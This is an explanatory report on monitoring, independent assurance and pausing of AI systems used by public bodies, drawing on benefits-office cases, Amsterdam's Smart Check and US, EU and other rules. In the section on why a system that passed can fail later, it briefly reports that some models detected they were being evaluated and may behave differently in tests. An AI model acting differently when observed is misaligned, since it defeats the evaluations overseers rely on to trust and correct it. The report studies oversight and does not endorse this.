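# Monitoring, independent assurance and pausing of AI systems in government

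## What a public body must be able to do once an AI system is live

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to score, sort, identify and advise people. Most of the checking happens before launch, when officials test a system, assess its risks and approve it. Operational accountability is a public body's ability, after launch, to show how a live system (one whose outputs affect actual cases) is performing, to answer for it, and to stop or correct it. US federal agencies alone listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, and about half of these had reached a pilot or full deployment, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

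In an invented example, a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a month, of which 8,000 are valid. It buys a model that gives each claim a risk score, and its clerks refuse nearly every claim that scores above a set threshold. For three months the office refuses about 160 valid claims a month, close to the number expected from tests before launch. Then a large payroll company changes the format in which it reports wages, and the model starts counting some people's pay twice. The office now refuses 640 valid claims a month. Nothing alerts it to the change, because the software still runs, the scores still arrive and the clerks are keeping up with their work.

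The office now needs four abilities. The first is noticing the change, which is hard because a person wrongly refused looks the same in the office's own figures as a person rightly refused. Someone must therefore establish verified outcomes for a share of the claims by working out the correct answers independently of the score.

The public body must also have the finding independently verified. The company that supplies the model may say that the claimants have changed and the model has not, and the manager who argued for buying it may want to believe this. Independent assurance is the judgement of someone who did not build, sell or run the system and has no stake in the result.

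To stop the model, the office needs a person with the authority to order a pause, a contract that obliges the supplier to comply, and a fallback, such as manual handling, that can process 10,000 claims a month. To correct its mistakes, the office must find the people it wrongly refused, including those who never appealed, and pay them. This requires a record of what the model received and produced for each claim.

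An office can have one of these abilities but lack the next. *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* (Liss and Pradhan, 2024) describes US states that knew of errors in their benefits software but had to wait for the supplier, Deloitte, to fix them, while people risked losing health care and food. That software didn't use machine learning, but a state that depends on a supplier's model can have to wait in the same way.

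### Accountability as a relation

Scholars of public administration usually start from the definition of accountability in Bovens's 2007 article on the European Union, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. An actor, such as an official or an agency, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or an ombudsman. The forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. In the invented case, the office would report its refusal figures to a parliamentary committee, which would ask why people with certain employers fare so badly. As a result of the committee's verdict, the director might lose the job or the minister might have to fund repayments.

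Bovens's definition of accountability requires only that consequences be possible. He avoids the word "sanction" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone but still secure redress. He also argues that transparency is not enough for accountability, since an agency can publish a great deal without any particular forum scrutinising it. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found that fewer than one in five even require disclosure of the government's own algorithmic systems. Only 28 have independent oversight bodies for AI, although courts and parliaments can act as forums without specialising in AI.

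The actor remains human when a model does part of the work. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, applies Bovens's scheme to public-sector AI and places responsibility on the companies that provide systems and the agencies that buy and use them. She notes that most such systems inform human decisions rather than replace them. A forum therefore has to examine both how the model reached its output and what the official did with it, which even good figures about the model would not show.

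Bovens's accountability relationship has two parties and leaves out the refused claimant. *A relationship and not a thing (2022)* adds the affected public as a third party, with courts often acting as arbiter when people contest a harm. This correction is useful because a committee could accept the office's explanation and close its inquiry while leaving every refused claimant unpaid.

Independent assurance also fits the definition. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations (2021)* distinguishes direct accountability, through openness to the public, from indirect accountability, through openness to auditors, and argues that both are real accountability. The indirect form matters in a benefits office because an auditor can read individual claim files that the office could never publish.

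### What "operational" adds

In Bovens's sense of accountability, the actor explains its conduct after the fact. An inquiry that reported two years after the payroll change would fully meet his definition, but by then the office would have wrongly refused about 11,500 more claims than if the model had kept its original error rate.

Operational accountability requires evidence and powers that are available while the system is running. This stretches the concept of accountability, because Bovens distinguishes it from control, which includes giving orders in advance, and the power to pause a model is a form of control. Accountability and control belong together here because a forum that can only judge past conduct cannot protect future claimants, and officials who can pause a system need evidence to justify doing so.

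In Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* (2026), Arthur Sidney, an attorney and former congressional chief of staff, argues that the real test comes after a system has passed its reviews, when someone suspects that staff are relying on it outside the assumptions behind its approval. He wants a person inside the agency who can halt or narrow its use without first going through the legal, procurement and technical departments. He also wants a record of who approved the system, within what limits, what changed afterwards and who decided to continue, and contracts that secure access to logs and notice of changes.

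Sidney's piece is opinion and does not count the agencies that lack these things. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) provides some evidence from interviews with officials at six German agencies. Data protection and security units there held real power, including vetoes, but they became involved when a project team reported an event, which could be a new project, a new kind of data or a new stage of deployment. The officials did not generally see oversight as continuing after a system was approved. The study interviewed six people recruited through one training course, so it cannot show how common this is. The same weakness appears in the invented case, where the payroll company made the change and so nobody in the office had an event to report.

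Records make it possible to review a live system's decisions later. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that outsiders must be able to understand the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it, because otherwise nobody can review or contest it. With a live model, both depend on details such as version numbers. If an office refuses a claim in April, the supplier updates the model in May and the claimant appeals in July, the office has to know which version scored the claim. Caputo proposes extending the official record of agency decisions with a dossier on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions.

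### The systems and the people around them

Four kinds of system need different treatment once they are live.

- **Risk scores** attach a number or category to a case. Agencies use them to select claims for investigation, direct police patrols or choose buildings for fire inspection. If someone later establishes the right answer, the agency can count the errors.
- **Biometric matching** compares a face, fingerprint or other bodily trait with stored records. It can match the wrong person or miss the right one, and Busuioc points to repeated findings that facial recognition makes more errors on minorities.
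- **Chatbots and drafting tools** produce text, for which there may be many acceptable answers and many subtly wrong ones. New Zealand's business ministry first tried AI for drafting ministers' replies to letters in March 2026, the month in which it abandoned work on its AI policy, as Pennington (2026), in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended*, reported.
- **Agents** are systems, now usually built on language models, that carry out a task over several steps by using other software. They often cross departmental boundaries, and Schmitz and colleagues argue that they generate far too many events for oversight that works by one-off approval.

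The same type of AI can be high-stakes or low-stakes depending on how it is used. GovExec (2026) found text summarising, prediction and chatbots among both the high-impact and the low-impact uses in the US federal inventory. The federal government classes AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies placed 445 uses in this category for 2025.

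A real system in New Zealand is similar enough to the invented one to show who the parties are. The agency is the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the public insurer that pays people who cannot work after an injury. In *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider*, Bradley (2026) used internal documents to describe a tool that reads medical notes, letters and call transcripts and flags claims that ACC might suspend. The suppliers are Anthropic, whose language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 reads the documents, and Snowflake, whose data platform hosts the tool. The front-line staff are case managers, who review each flag, and clinical advisers, who assess the cases managers refer. The affected people are claimants with sprains, strains and similar injuries.

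*ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026) reports ACC's position that humans make every decision and that the tool is not there to cut costs. Humans do make every decision, but that does not establish that the decisions are correct. In the trial, clinical advisers recommended suspension in about 15 percent of the claims that staff had found by hand and in 23.5 percent of those that the tool had found. These figures show that the tool is better at finding claims that advisers will agree to suspend, but not whether the suspensions were correct. That is especially uncertain because ACC told staff who referred a claim to ask "why you think incapacity is not related to the covered injury", which is a leading question. A report published by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS, 2024) notes that human review of automated decisions is not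 always meaningful.

ACC gave no breakdown of outcomes for the claims its AI tool flagged, so nobody outside ACC can check how many suspensions the tool contributed to. The researcher and advocate Warren Forster believes that thousands of people may not know AI played a part in their suspension. That number looks high, because the tool had flagged a little over 2,100 claims since June 2026, and at the trial's rate these would produce about 500 recommendations to suspend. Since the trial, ACC has lowered the minimum time on compensation from 70 days to 50, so the live tool screens people whom the trial never covered. Suspension letters have nearly quadrupled since 2021, but the tool cannot explain the whole rise because the trial began only in October 2025.

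Two further parties, the assurer and the accountable official, are harder to identify in this case. ACC analysed the trial itself and found that the tool behaved fairly across gender, age and ethnicity, though it warned that some age groups were too small for certainty. This check was sensible but not independent. The accountable official is the named person who accepts the risk of a system and can order it stopped. Two of ACC's deputy chief executives have answered questions about the tool in public, which is valuable but does not establish which of them could switch it off.

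Naming such a person is one way to address what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an organisation's conduct that outsiders cannot tell whom to hold responsible. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* requires Australian agencies to appoint officials accountable for AI policy and an owner for each use within the policy's scope. The owner must monitor that use regularly and re-validate the original assessment when required. However, agencies can split either role between several people, which brings back part of the problem. The standard's list of duties for accountable officials does not include the power to stop a system.

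Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors were involved in 72 percent of the fully deployed US federal uses for which agencies had disclosed who did the development. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's algorithms, warns that an agency may lack the information it needs to govern a supplier's system without clear terms at the time of purchase.

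### Why a government differs from a private user

A shop whose software turns away good customers loses them to a competitor, and the falling sales are both a warning and a penalty. A benefits office gets no such warning or penalty, because the people it wrongly turns away cannot go elsewhere. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes the case of Marie Noon, a Michigan woman who was eligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state denied her coverage in 2025 because of an error in its benefits system, again conventional software, and reversed the denial only after months of pushback. There was no other Medicaid programme she could use instead. According to ACS (2025), Australia's professional body for computing, the country's policy accepts that government must meet a higher ethical and safety standard than the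 private sector.

The office must also decide each case lawfully. Suppose that it pays 200 invalid claims every month, before and after the payroll change. Its decisions would then be 96.4 percent correct at launch and still 91.6 percent correct after the model has gone wrong. That might satisfy a firm sorting sales leads, but the office owes each of the 640 people a correct decision and a reason for it, apart from any monitoring duties added by newer rules on government AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability* guidance asks agencies to ensure that the agency or the relevant decision-maker stays responsible for a decision in which AI played a part, and to consider what record to keep of the decision-maker's reasoning. This is harder than with older software. Brookings observes that administrators can trace an odd result from a database query step by step, but may be unable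 to explain or reproduce an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit.

A model also repeats an error on every claim with the same feature. A clerk who misreads payslips harms only the people in that clerk's pile, and a colleague may catch the mistake, but a second clerk looking at the model's score has no better chance of seeing the fault. The best-known example of a repeated error is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful welfare debts by simple averaging, without machine learning. Uniform errors are easier to trace, because once the office understands the fault, it can search its records for everyone whose pay the model counted twice. It could not do this for mistakes scattered among forty clerks.

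Finally, a public body, unlike a firm withdrawing a faulty product, has to keep providing what the law requires. A recent cyber incident in Britain, though unconnected with AI, illustrates this. On 27 November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, took some online services offline as a precaution and told the public that regular payments would continue as normal (DWP, 2026). *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* (Peters, 2026) reported that accounts for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, were back six days later, with a warning that access might be intermittent. Regular payments did not depend on the website, but people who needed to open a claim or report a change were worse affected. Citizens Advice's *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack* offered them help with backdating claims and avoiding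 sanctions.

Pausability is the practical ability to pause a system quickly without stopping the service that uses it, and it depends on staff as much as on software. If a clerk needs half an hour to decide a claim by hand, the invented office would need 5,000 hours of work a month, or about 36 full-time clerks, to replace its model. If it cut those posts to pay for the model, it still has the formal power to pause the model but can't use it without stopping the service.

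## What checks before purchase and launch can and cannot show

Before the hypothetical benefits office launched its model, it would normally have read the supplier's documents, tested the model on past claims, assessed its likely impact, approved its security, run a pilot and asked a senior official to sign off on the remaining risk. All six checks produce evidence about one version of a model doing one job for one group of people. After the payroll company changed its format, much of the paperwork no longer described the live system, even though it was still in order.

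### What each check shows, and for how long

Supplier documents should describe a system's purpose, training data and test results, but suppliers often leave out the data and results. In *Disclosure or Marketing*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that a coalition of US state and local governments asks suppliers to complete. They interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies, and two of the researchers scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale. Sixteen forms earned the top score for describing the system's uses and limits, but 22 earned the lowest score for training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. Suppliers that did give figures typically described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary", so a buyer could not tell whether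 a claim of 90 percent accuracy was relevant to its own cases.

The interviews help to explain the gaps. Suppliers treated the form as a chance to advertise, and feared that competitors would obtain their methods through public records requests. Many had built their product on another company's model and could not see its training data. A longer questionnaire would not solve these problems, and Kuehnert and colleagues suggest combining the forms with independent audits, pilots and testing. They studied voluntary disclosure, so a contract that required confidential answers might produce more information. Even a full answer goes out of date when the supplier releases a new version.

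To test a model on held-out data, developers set aside some past cases, train the model on the rest and compare its outputs on the set-aside cases with the recorded answers. The office used this test to estimate that it would wrongly refuse about 160 of its 8,000 valid claims a month, or 2 percent. It can also break down the error rate by age or nationality. However, the recorded answers are usually past staff decisions, so a model that repeats the staff's mistakes will score well. The result holds only while new claims resemble the old ones and the supplier does not change the model.

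Some agencies can't run such a test. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that the National Office for Identity Data could not independently verify that its outsourced algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly.

US federal agencies are due to get help with testing AI models. In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency. It covers USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI models before deciding what to buy. MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership* reports that CAISI will choose and interpret benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and test models hands-on. The partners also promise guidelines for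 assessments before launch and tools for measuring performance afterwards, but NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) gives no date for either. GSA wants the work to help agencies adopt AI both faster and more securely.

An impact assessment is a forecast based on reasoning rather than measurement. Officials write down whom the system could harm, how serious the harm would be, which laws apply and how they will reduce the risk. The assessment holds until the system's purpose, the policy or the affected people change. If the office started using its risk score to pick claimants for fraud interviews, an assessment that covered only wrongful refusals would no longer be enough.

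Security authorisation shows that reviewers accept the system's protection against intruders, leaks and tampering, but the system's scores can still be wrong. Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often treat security and management certificates (SOC 2 and ISO) as signs of a supplier's general competence, but no comparable certificates exist for bias or model behaviour. An authorisation goes out of date when the software, hosting or list of people with access changes. Six of the nine organisations that the Netherlands Court of Audit examined did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm.

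A pilot tests the system on new cases with the staff who will use it, so it can reveal delays, misunderstandings and errors that a test on old files would miss. But pilots are usually too small to reveal less common errors reliably. Suppose a fifth of the office's valid claimants have several employers, and the model wrongly refuses 6 percent of them. A pilot of 125 claims would include about 100 valid ones, 20 of them from this group, and would have a 29 percent chance of showing no such error. Pilot results also lose their value when the office extends the system to other groups, or when staff give it less attention than they did during the pilot.

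Finally, a senior official accepts the remaining risk. In UK departments the senior responsible owner authorises the launch, according to *Beyond the Questionnaire* (2026). The signature records who decided to go ahead and on what grounds, but it adds no evidence about the system. The authorisation should lapse when any of those grounds no longer holds. Unless it has an end date or a condition, nobody has to review it.

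### Why a system that passed can fail later

A model's overall error rate can rise because the population changes, and not only because the data change their meaning, as they did in the payroll case. Suppose the office's model wrongly refuses 1 percent of valid claims from people with one employer and 6 percent from people with several, who make up a fifth of claimants. The overall rate is 2 percent, or 160 claims a month. If the share with several employers doubles to two fifths, the overall rate rises to 3 percent, or 240 claims a month, although the model is as accurate for each group as before.

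The supplier can also change the model. An update may rank claims better on average but give them all higher scores. If the office keeps its old threshold for refusal, it will refuse more people, even though the supplier can truthfully report an improvement. Participants at workshops NIST held in 2025 described the difficulty of "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" and of making sure they could monitor new features.

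Staff find new uses for a system that seems to work. A score that is good enough to decide which claims a clerk reads first may not be good enough to decide which claims to refuse. Extending the same use to new people raises a similar problem. New Zealand's ACC did this after its trial, when it lowered the minimum time people had to have been on compensation for the tool to cover them.

People also adapt to the system. If advisers notice that irregular pay leads to refusals, they may tell clients to report a monthly average, and the score will partly measure who has had advice. Clerks may read files less closely once they have agreed with the score a few hundred times, and miss errors they would have caught during the pilot.

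Lastly, the tests may not have covered the real workflow. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two AI tools in a large public school system, one that estimates young children's body measurements from photographs and one that analyses their speech for signs of learning difficulties. Both showed technical promise but stalled because broader use depended on matters such as data-sharing rules and referral routes. Testing the models would not reveal these problems, since a correct flag helps a child only if someone qualified can follow it up.

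*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's reasons why controlled tests do not predict live behaviour, mainly for generative AI. Test environments leave out the many ways real users interact with a system. Benchmarks don't measure the larger systems and workflows that models are usually part of. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests. The same input can also produce different outputs. A chatbot that gets a question wrong one time in 50 will probably pass a single test, but if 10,000 people ask that question, about 200 will get a wrong answer.

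The three workshops and 87 papers that Rao and colleagues drew on are good evidence that these problems occur, but not of how often they occur. Independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems are scarce, as *Applied and Filtered* notes, so nobody can say what share of approved systems later fail.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports figures from a city official showing that more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found real problems, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

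The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It did not use gender or nationality. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and carried out nearly every available check. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists assessments of data protection, human rights and AI impact, as well as a security scan. The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project, but in March 2022 the Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, called for the city to stop. The team removed age and some other variables and continued.

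Before the pilot, the city ran the model on about eleven months of recent applications. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to flag people wrongly if they had a non-Western nationality, and 14 percent more likely to flag men wrongly than women. The city checked its caseworkers in the same way, which few governments do, and found that they were instead biased against women and Dutch nationals.

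Whether the model counted as biased depended partly on the measure. The city looked at the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse, wrongly flagging 17.7 percent of them compared with 13.7 percent of Dutch applicants. But *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a methodology published by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, points out that among the people flagged, the model was wrong more often about the Dutch (39.6 percent) than about the non-Dutch (33.3 percent). If groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, reducing one of these gaps tends to widen the other.

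The city then reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants whose applications had needed investigation and non-Western applicants whose applications had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. This weakened the link the model had learned between a migration background and risk. On the pre-pilot applications, the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers.

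In the spring and summer of 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. Lighthouse Reports found that the model sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and that its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also returned, but in the opposite direction, with the model 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

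The city's own account is more positive. According to the pilot's project page on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The newsroom's account of the model's accuracy deserves more weight because it rests on detailed counts that the city supplied, whereas the project page gives no figures. The newsroom's account is still open to doubt, since the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

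The two accounts disagree less about bias than they appear to. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men. A 22 percent difference would then mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men. Even if the model treated both groups alike, a gap of that size would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time. It is fair to call that result "inconclusive", but the uncertainty is also a reason not to continue on real applicants without better evidence.

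The model probably produced too many flags because its threshold was too low for real applications. More than half of the training cases had the label "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the beneficiary population. The city could have raised the threshold. Lighthouse Reports offers no such simple explanation for the reversed bias.

In November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had advised the city on the project, recommended ending it. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot. The project manager had wanted about another year for testing, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. The city council endorsed the decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

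Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. In an MIT Technology Review story republished by the Pulitzer Center, Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". His objection is a good one, but it is a stronger reason to correct the manual process than to keep a model that had not proved better.

### Carrying early checks into live use

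Smart Check is also evidence for checking early. The city discovered the first version's bias against migrants by re-examining applications, without affecting the applicants. If it had launched that version and relied on monitoring, it would have learned the same thing by investigating innocent people. Monitoring can limit how long a harm lasts, but it detects the harm only after someone has suffered it. Early checks do less harm, yet Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

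Early checks also give officials a chance to reject a system or limit its use before staff and budgets depend on it. Legara and colleagues recommend deciding in stages whether an institution is ready for internal validation, a limited pilot or broader use. Early checks also provide a baseline for judging later results. The benefits office can recognise 640 wrongful refusals as a fault only because its tests led it to expect 160.

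*Beyond the Questionnaire*, a concept paper from doctoral research at the University of Portsmouth, proposes building on the UK's existing checks in this way. UK departments already complete assurance questionnaires, data protection and equality assessments, and public transparency records. The proposal keeps these as the first of four "pillars" and adds three more:

- **Model activation** is the handover to live service. The department records what normal inputs and results look like in the first weeks, sets alert thresholds and agrees who will monitor the system.
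- **Operational response** means comparing live behaviour with that baseline, alerting the senior responsible owner when it diverges, and retraining, restricting or withdrawing the system if necessary.
- **Closed-loop learning** means analysing incidents, updating risk lists and purchasing requirements, and sharing the lessons with other departments.

The paper compares this scheme with the EU's AI Act, the UK government's AI Playbook, NIST's risk framework and the OECD's AI principles. All four cover the period before launch, three of them in detail, but only the AI Act treats activation as a separate step, and only partly. None sets up a way for public bodies to share lessons with each other.

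A baseline would have helped the benefits office, where the payroll change would have appeared as a sudden jump in recorded wages. It would have helped Amsterdam less, because Smart Check performed badly from its first live weeks and a baseline taken then would have recorded the fault as normal. Activation therefore needs a record of what the system usually does, verified outcomes, and a comparison with results from before launch. No department has yet tested the scheme, so there is no evidence that it improves results. One person coded the four frameworks, and about six discussions with officials informed the design.

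Some of what it calls for is simple administrative work, such as updating a system's public record after an incident. Amsterdam's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. The entry still describes the model as treating almost all groups more equally than the old process did and assessing applications better than staff do.

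## What the rules require after launch, and how US agencies complied

If an office's model begins to refuse 640 valid claims a month, whether the office has a specific duty to detect the fault and switch the model off depends on where it is. US federal agencies have such a duty for their most consequential AI, and had until 3 April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place or stop using the systems. Comparable rules elsewhere are not yet in force or set no such deadline, so most of the evidence on what such a rule achieves comes from the United States.

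### The US memorandum M-25-21

The duty to monitor comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum, numbered M-25-21, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB is the White House office that carries out the president's policies on how the federal government runs itself. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) describes the memorandum and its 2024 predecessor as binding guidance for agencies. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot sue under it when an agency fails to monitor a model.

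The memorandum covers AI that federal agencies build or buy for their own use, including very simple statistical models. It excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It would not apply to the Michigan benefits system that wrongly denied Marie Noon coverage, both because that system is conventional software and because it is a state system.

OMB defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on civil rights, privacy, health, critical infrastructure, and access to government services, housing, credit or employment. AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. OMB presumes 15 kinds of use to be high-impact, including deciding who may receive benefits, identifying criminal suspects and screening applicants for federal jobs. To rebut the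 presumption, an official must explain in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition, and the agency must publish a summary.

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact AI, and monitoring is the main one that continues after launch. They must test each system and have people review it periodically, "where feasible", to find harm to its performance or security and possible breaches of privacy or civil rights law. Monitoring must be designed to detect changes in the system, its context and its data, which would cover a supplier's update and the payroll company's new format.

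However, OMB sets no frequency, sample size or acceptable error rate, and does not require verified outcomes. Suppose the benefits office worked out the right answer for 30 randomly chosen claims every quarter. It would find about two wrongful refusals a quarter after the payroll change, compared with about one every two quarters before it. These checks might satisfy the memorandum, but the numbers are too small to show reliably that the rate of wrongful refusals had risen.

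Agencies must also give high-impact AI a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable" and consistent with their existing practices. OMB does not define a fail-safe, which could be a limit beyond which the software passes a case to a clerk, or a switch that turns off the score. Agencies must give people affected by a decision access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

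OMB's rules are firmer about stopping the use of AI. Agencies had 365 days to document that they had put the minimum practices in place. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This requirement covers the AI function, not the whole information system, so the benefits office could switch off the score and keep its claims software.

This order to stop depends on whether safeguards are missing, not on whether the system causes harm. OMB separately requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", and to stop using it if they cannot properly reduce the risk. But OMB does not define an appropriate level. An office with all its documents in order could therefore keep running a model that wrongly refused 640 people a month until someone there judged its performance inappropriate.

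The requirement for independent review is also narrow. Someone in the agency that wants the system, who had no part in developing it, must review its impact assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must see any comments. The reviewer does not have to examine results from live use.

The memorandum exempts intelligence agencies from the minimum practices and does not cover AI in national security systems. It also exempts pilots that are limited in scale and duration and that the chief AI officer has certified, although agencies must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible. A US agency might be able to use the pilot exemption to run a trial like Amsterdam's Smart Check, with real consequences for applicants.

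A chief AI officer can also waive a minimum practice for a particular system if the officer finds in writing that following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid.

The 2024 memorandum, issued under President Biden, was stricter in several respects. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, notes that it required continuous monitoring, public notice in plain language and, for AI affecting people's rights, the chance to opt out. The 2025 version lets agencies decide how often and how thoroughly to reassess AI, and drops the general right to opt out. Friedler and Selbst put more weight on what survived, including the minimum practices and the order to stop using non-compliant AI. Friedler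 contributed to the 2024 memorandum, but both provisions are in the current text.

### The rules in the EU, Canada, the UK and Australia

Other governments differ in whether their rules have the force of law and in what would make an agency stop a system.

| Rule | Does it bind public bodies? | Who checks? | Does it order a stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: M-25-21 | Yes, federal agencies, as internal policy | Agencies' chief AI officers, who report to OMB | Yes, if minimum practices are missing |
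| EU: AI Act | Yes, by law, but the main duties start in December 2027 | National market surveillance authorities | Yes, if use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Yes, federal departments, as internal policy | Departments, overseen by the Treasury Board Secretariat | No automatic stop |
| UK: AI Playbook and data protection law | The playbook is guidance, but the law binds | The data protection regulator | The regulator can order one |
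| Australia: policy on responsible use of AI in government | Yes, most federal agencies, as internal policy | Agencies themselves, with the Digital Transformation Agency | Not among the listed duties of accountable officials |

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. A public body that uses such a system is a "deployer" under Article 26. It must assign competent people to oversee the system and must monitor it according to the supplier's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the supplier and the national authority without undue delay and suspend use. It must also immediately report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, first to the supplier and then to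 the authority.

This would help the claimants in the invented case more directly than M-25-21, because the harm itself would require the office to stop. But the office must first have a reason to suspect harm, and it may never find one if the supplier's instructions require only a check that the software is running. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control them. Unless another law requires longer, the office could lawfully delete the record of a claim before someone appeals nine months later.

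The Act also makes it harder to argue that a score is merely advice. A supplier can claim that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but a listed system that profiles individuals always counts as high-risk. A score that predicts which claimants are likely to be ineligible would normally count as high-risk even if a clerk made every decision.

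None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits. Systems already in service by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

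Canada's directive has applied to federal departments since 2019 and covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Departments must monitor outcomes on a schedule. For systems at the top two of its four impact levels, they must also have a contingency plan or backup in case the system becomes unavailable. A backup can also be used during a pause. If a department does not comply, the Treasury Board can choose how to respond, but the system does not automatically have to stop.

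*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) describes the impact assessment that the directive requires as mainly a check before launch. Its review of the 409 systems in Canada's federal AI register found that the entries focused on technical capabilities and efficiency, with little about staff judgement, training or how officials handle uncertainty. An outsider could therefore find a system in the register without learning whether anyone is monitoring it well.

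The UK has no general statute on government AI. Its AI Playbook advises departments to monitor their systems. Data protection law gives people the right to human intervention, and to contest the result, when a significant decision is based solely on automated processing. These rights do not apply if a clerk is meaningfully involved in each decision, which is how most government scoring tools are supposed to work. The regulator can also order an organisation to stop processing personal data. In Australia, national policy gives the owner of each AI use monitoring duties, and agencies largely judge their own compliance with them.

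### What agencies did by the deadline

For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 federal agencies how they had complied by 3 April 2026. The Department of Labor replied that it had paused or discontinued "any use case that did not meet federal standards", which does not show how many there were. Its new inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details.

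Two agencies kept high-impact uses running although their own records showed that required safeguards were incomplete. NASA told FedScoop that its only high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as in progress and the independent review as not completed. The Environmental Protection Agency's only deployed high-impact use had not yet met all the requirements either. Under the memorandum, both agencies should have stopped these uses unless they had waivers, and FedScoop did not report any.

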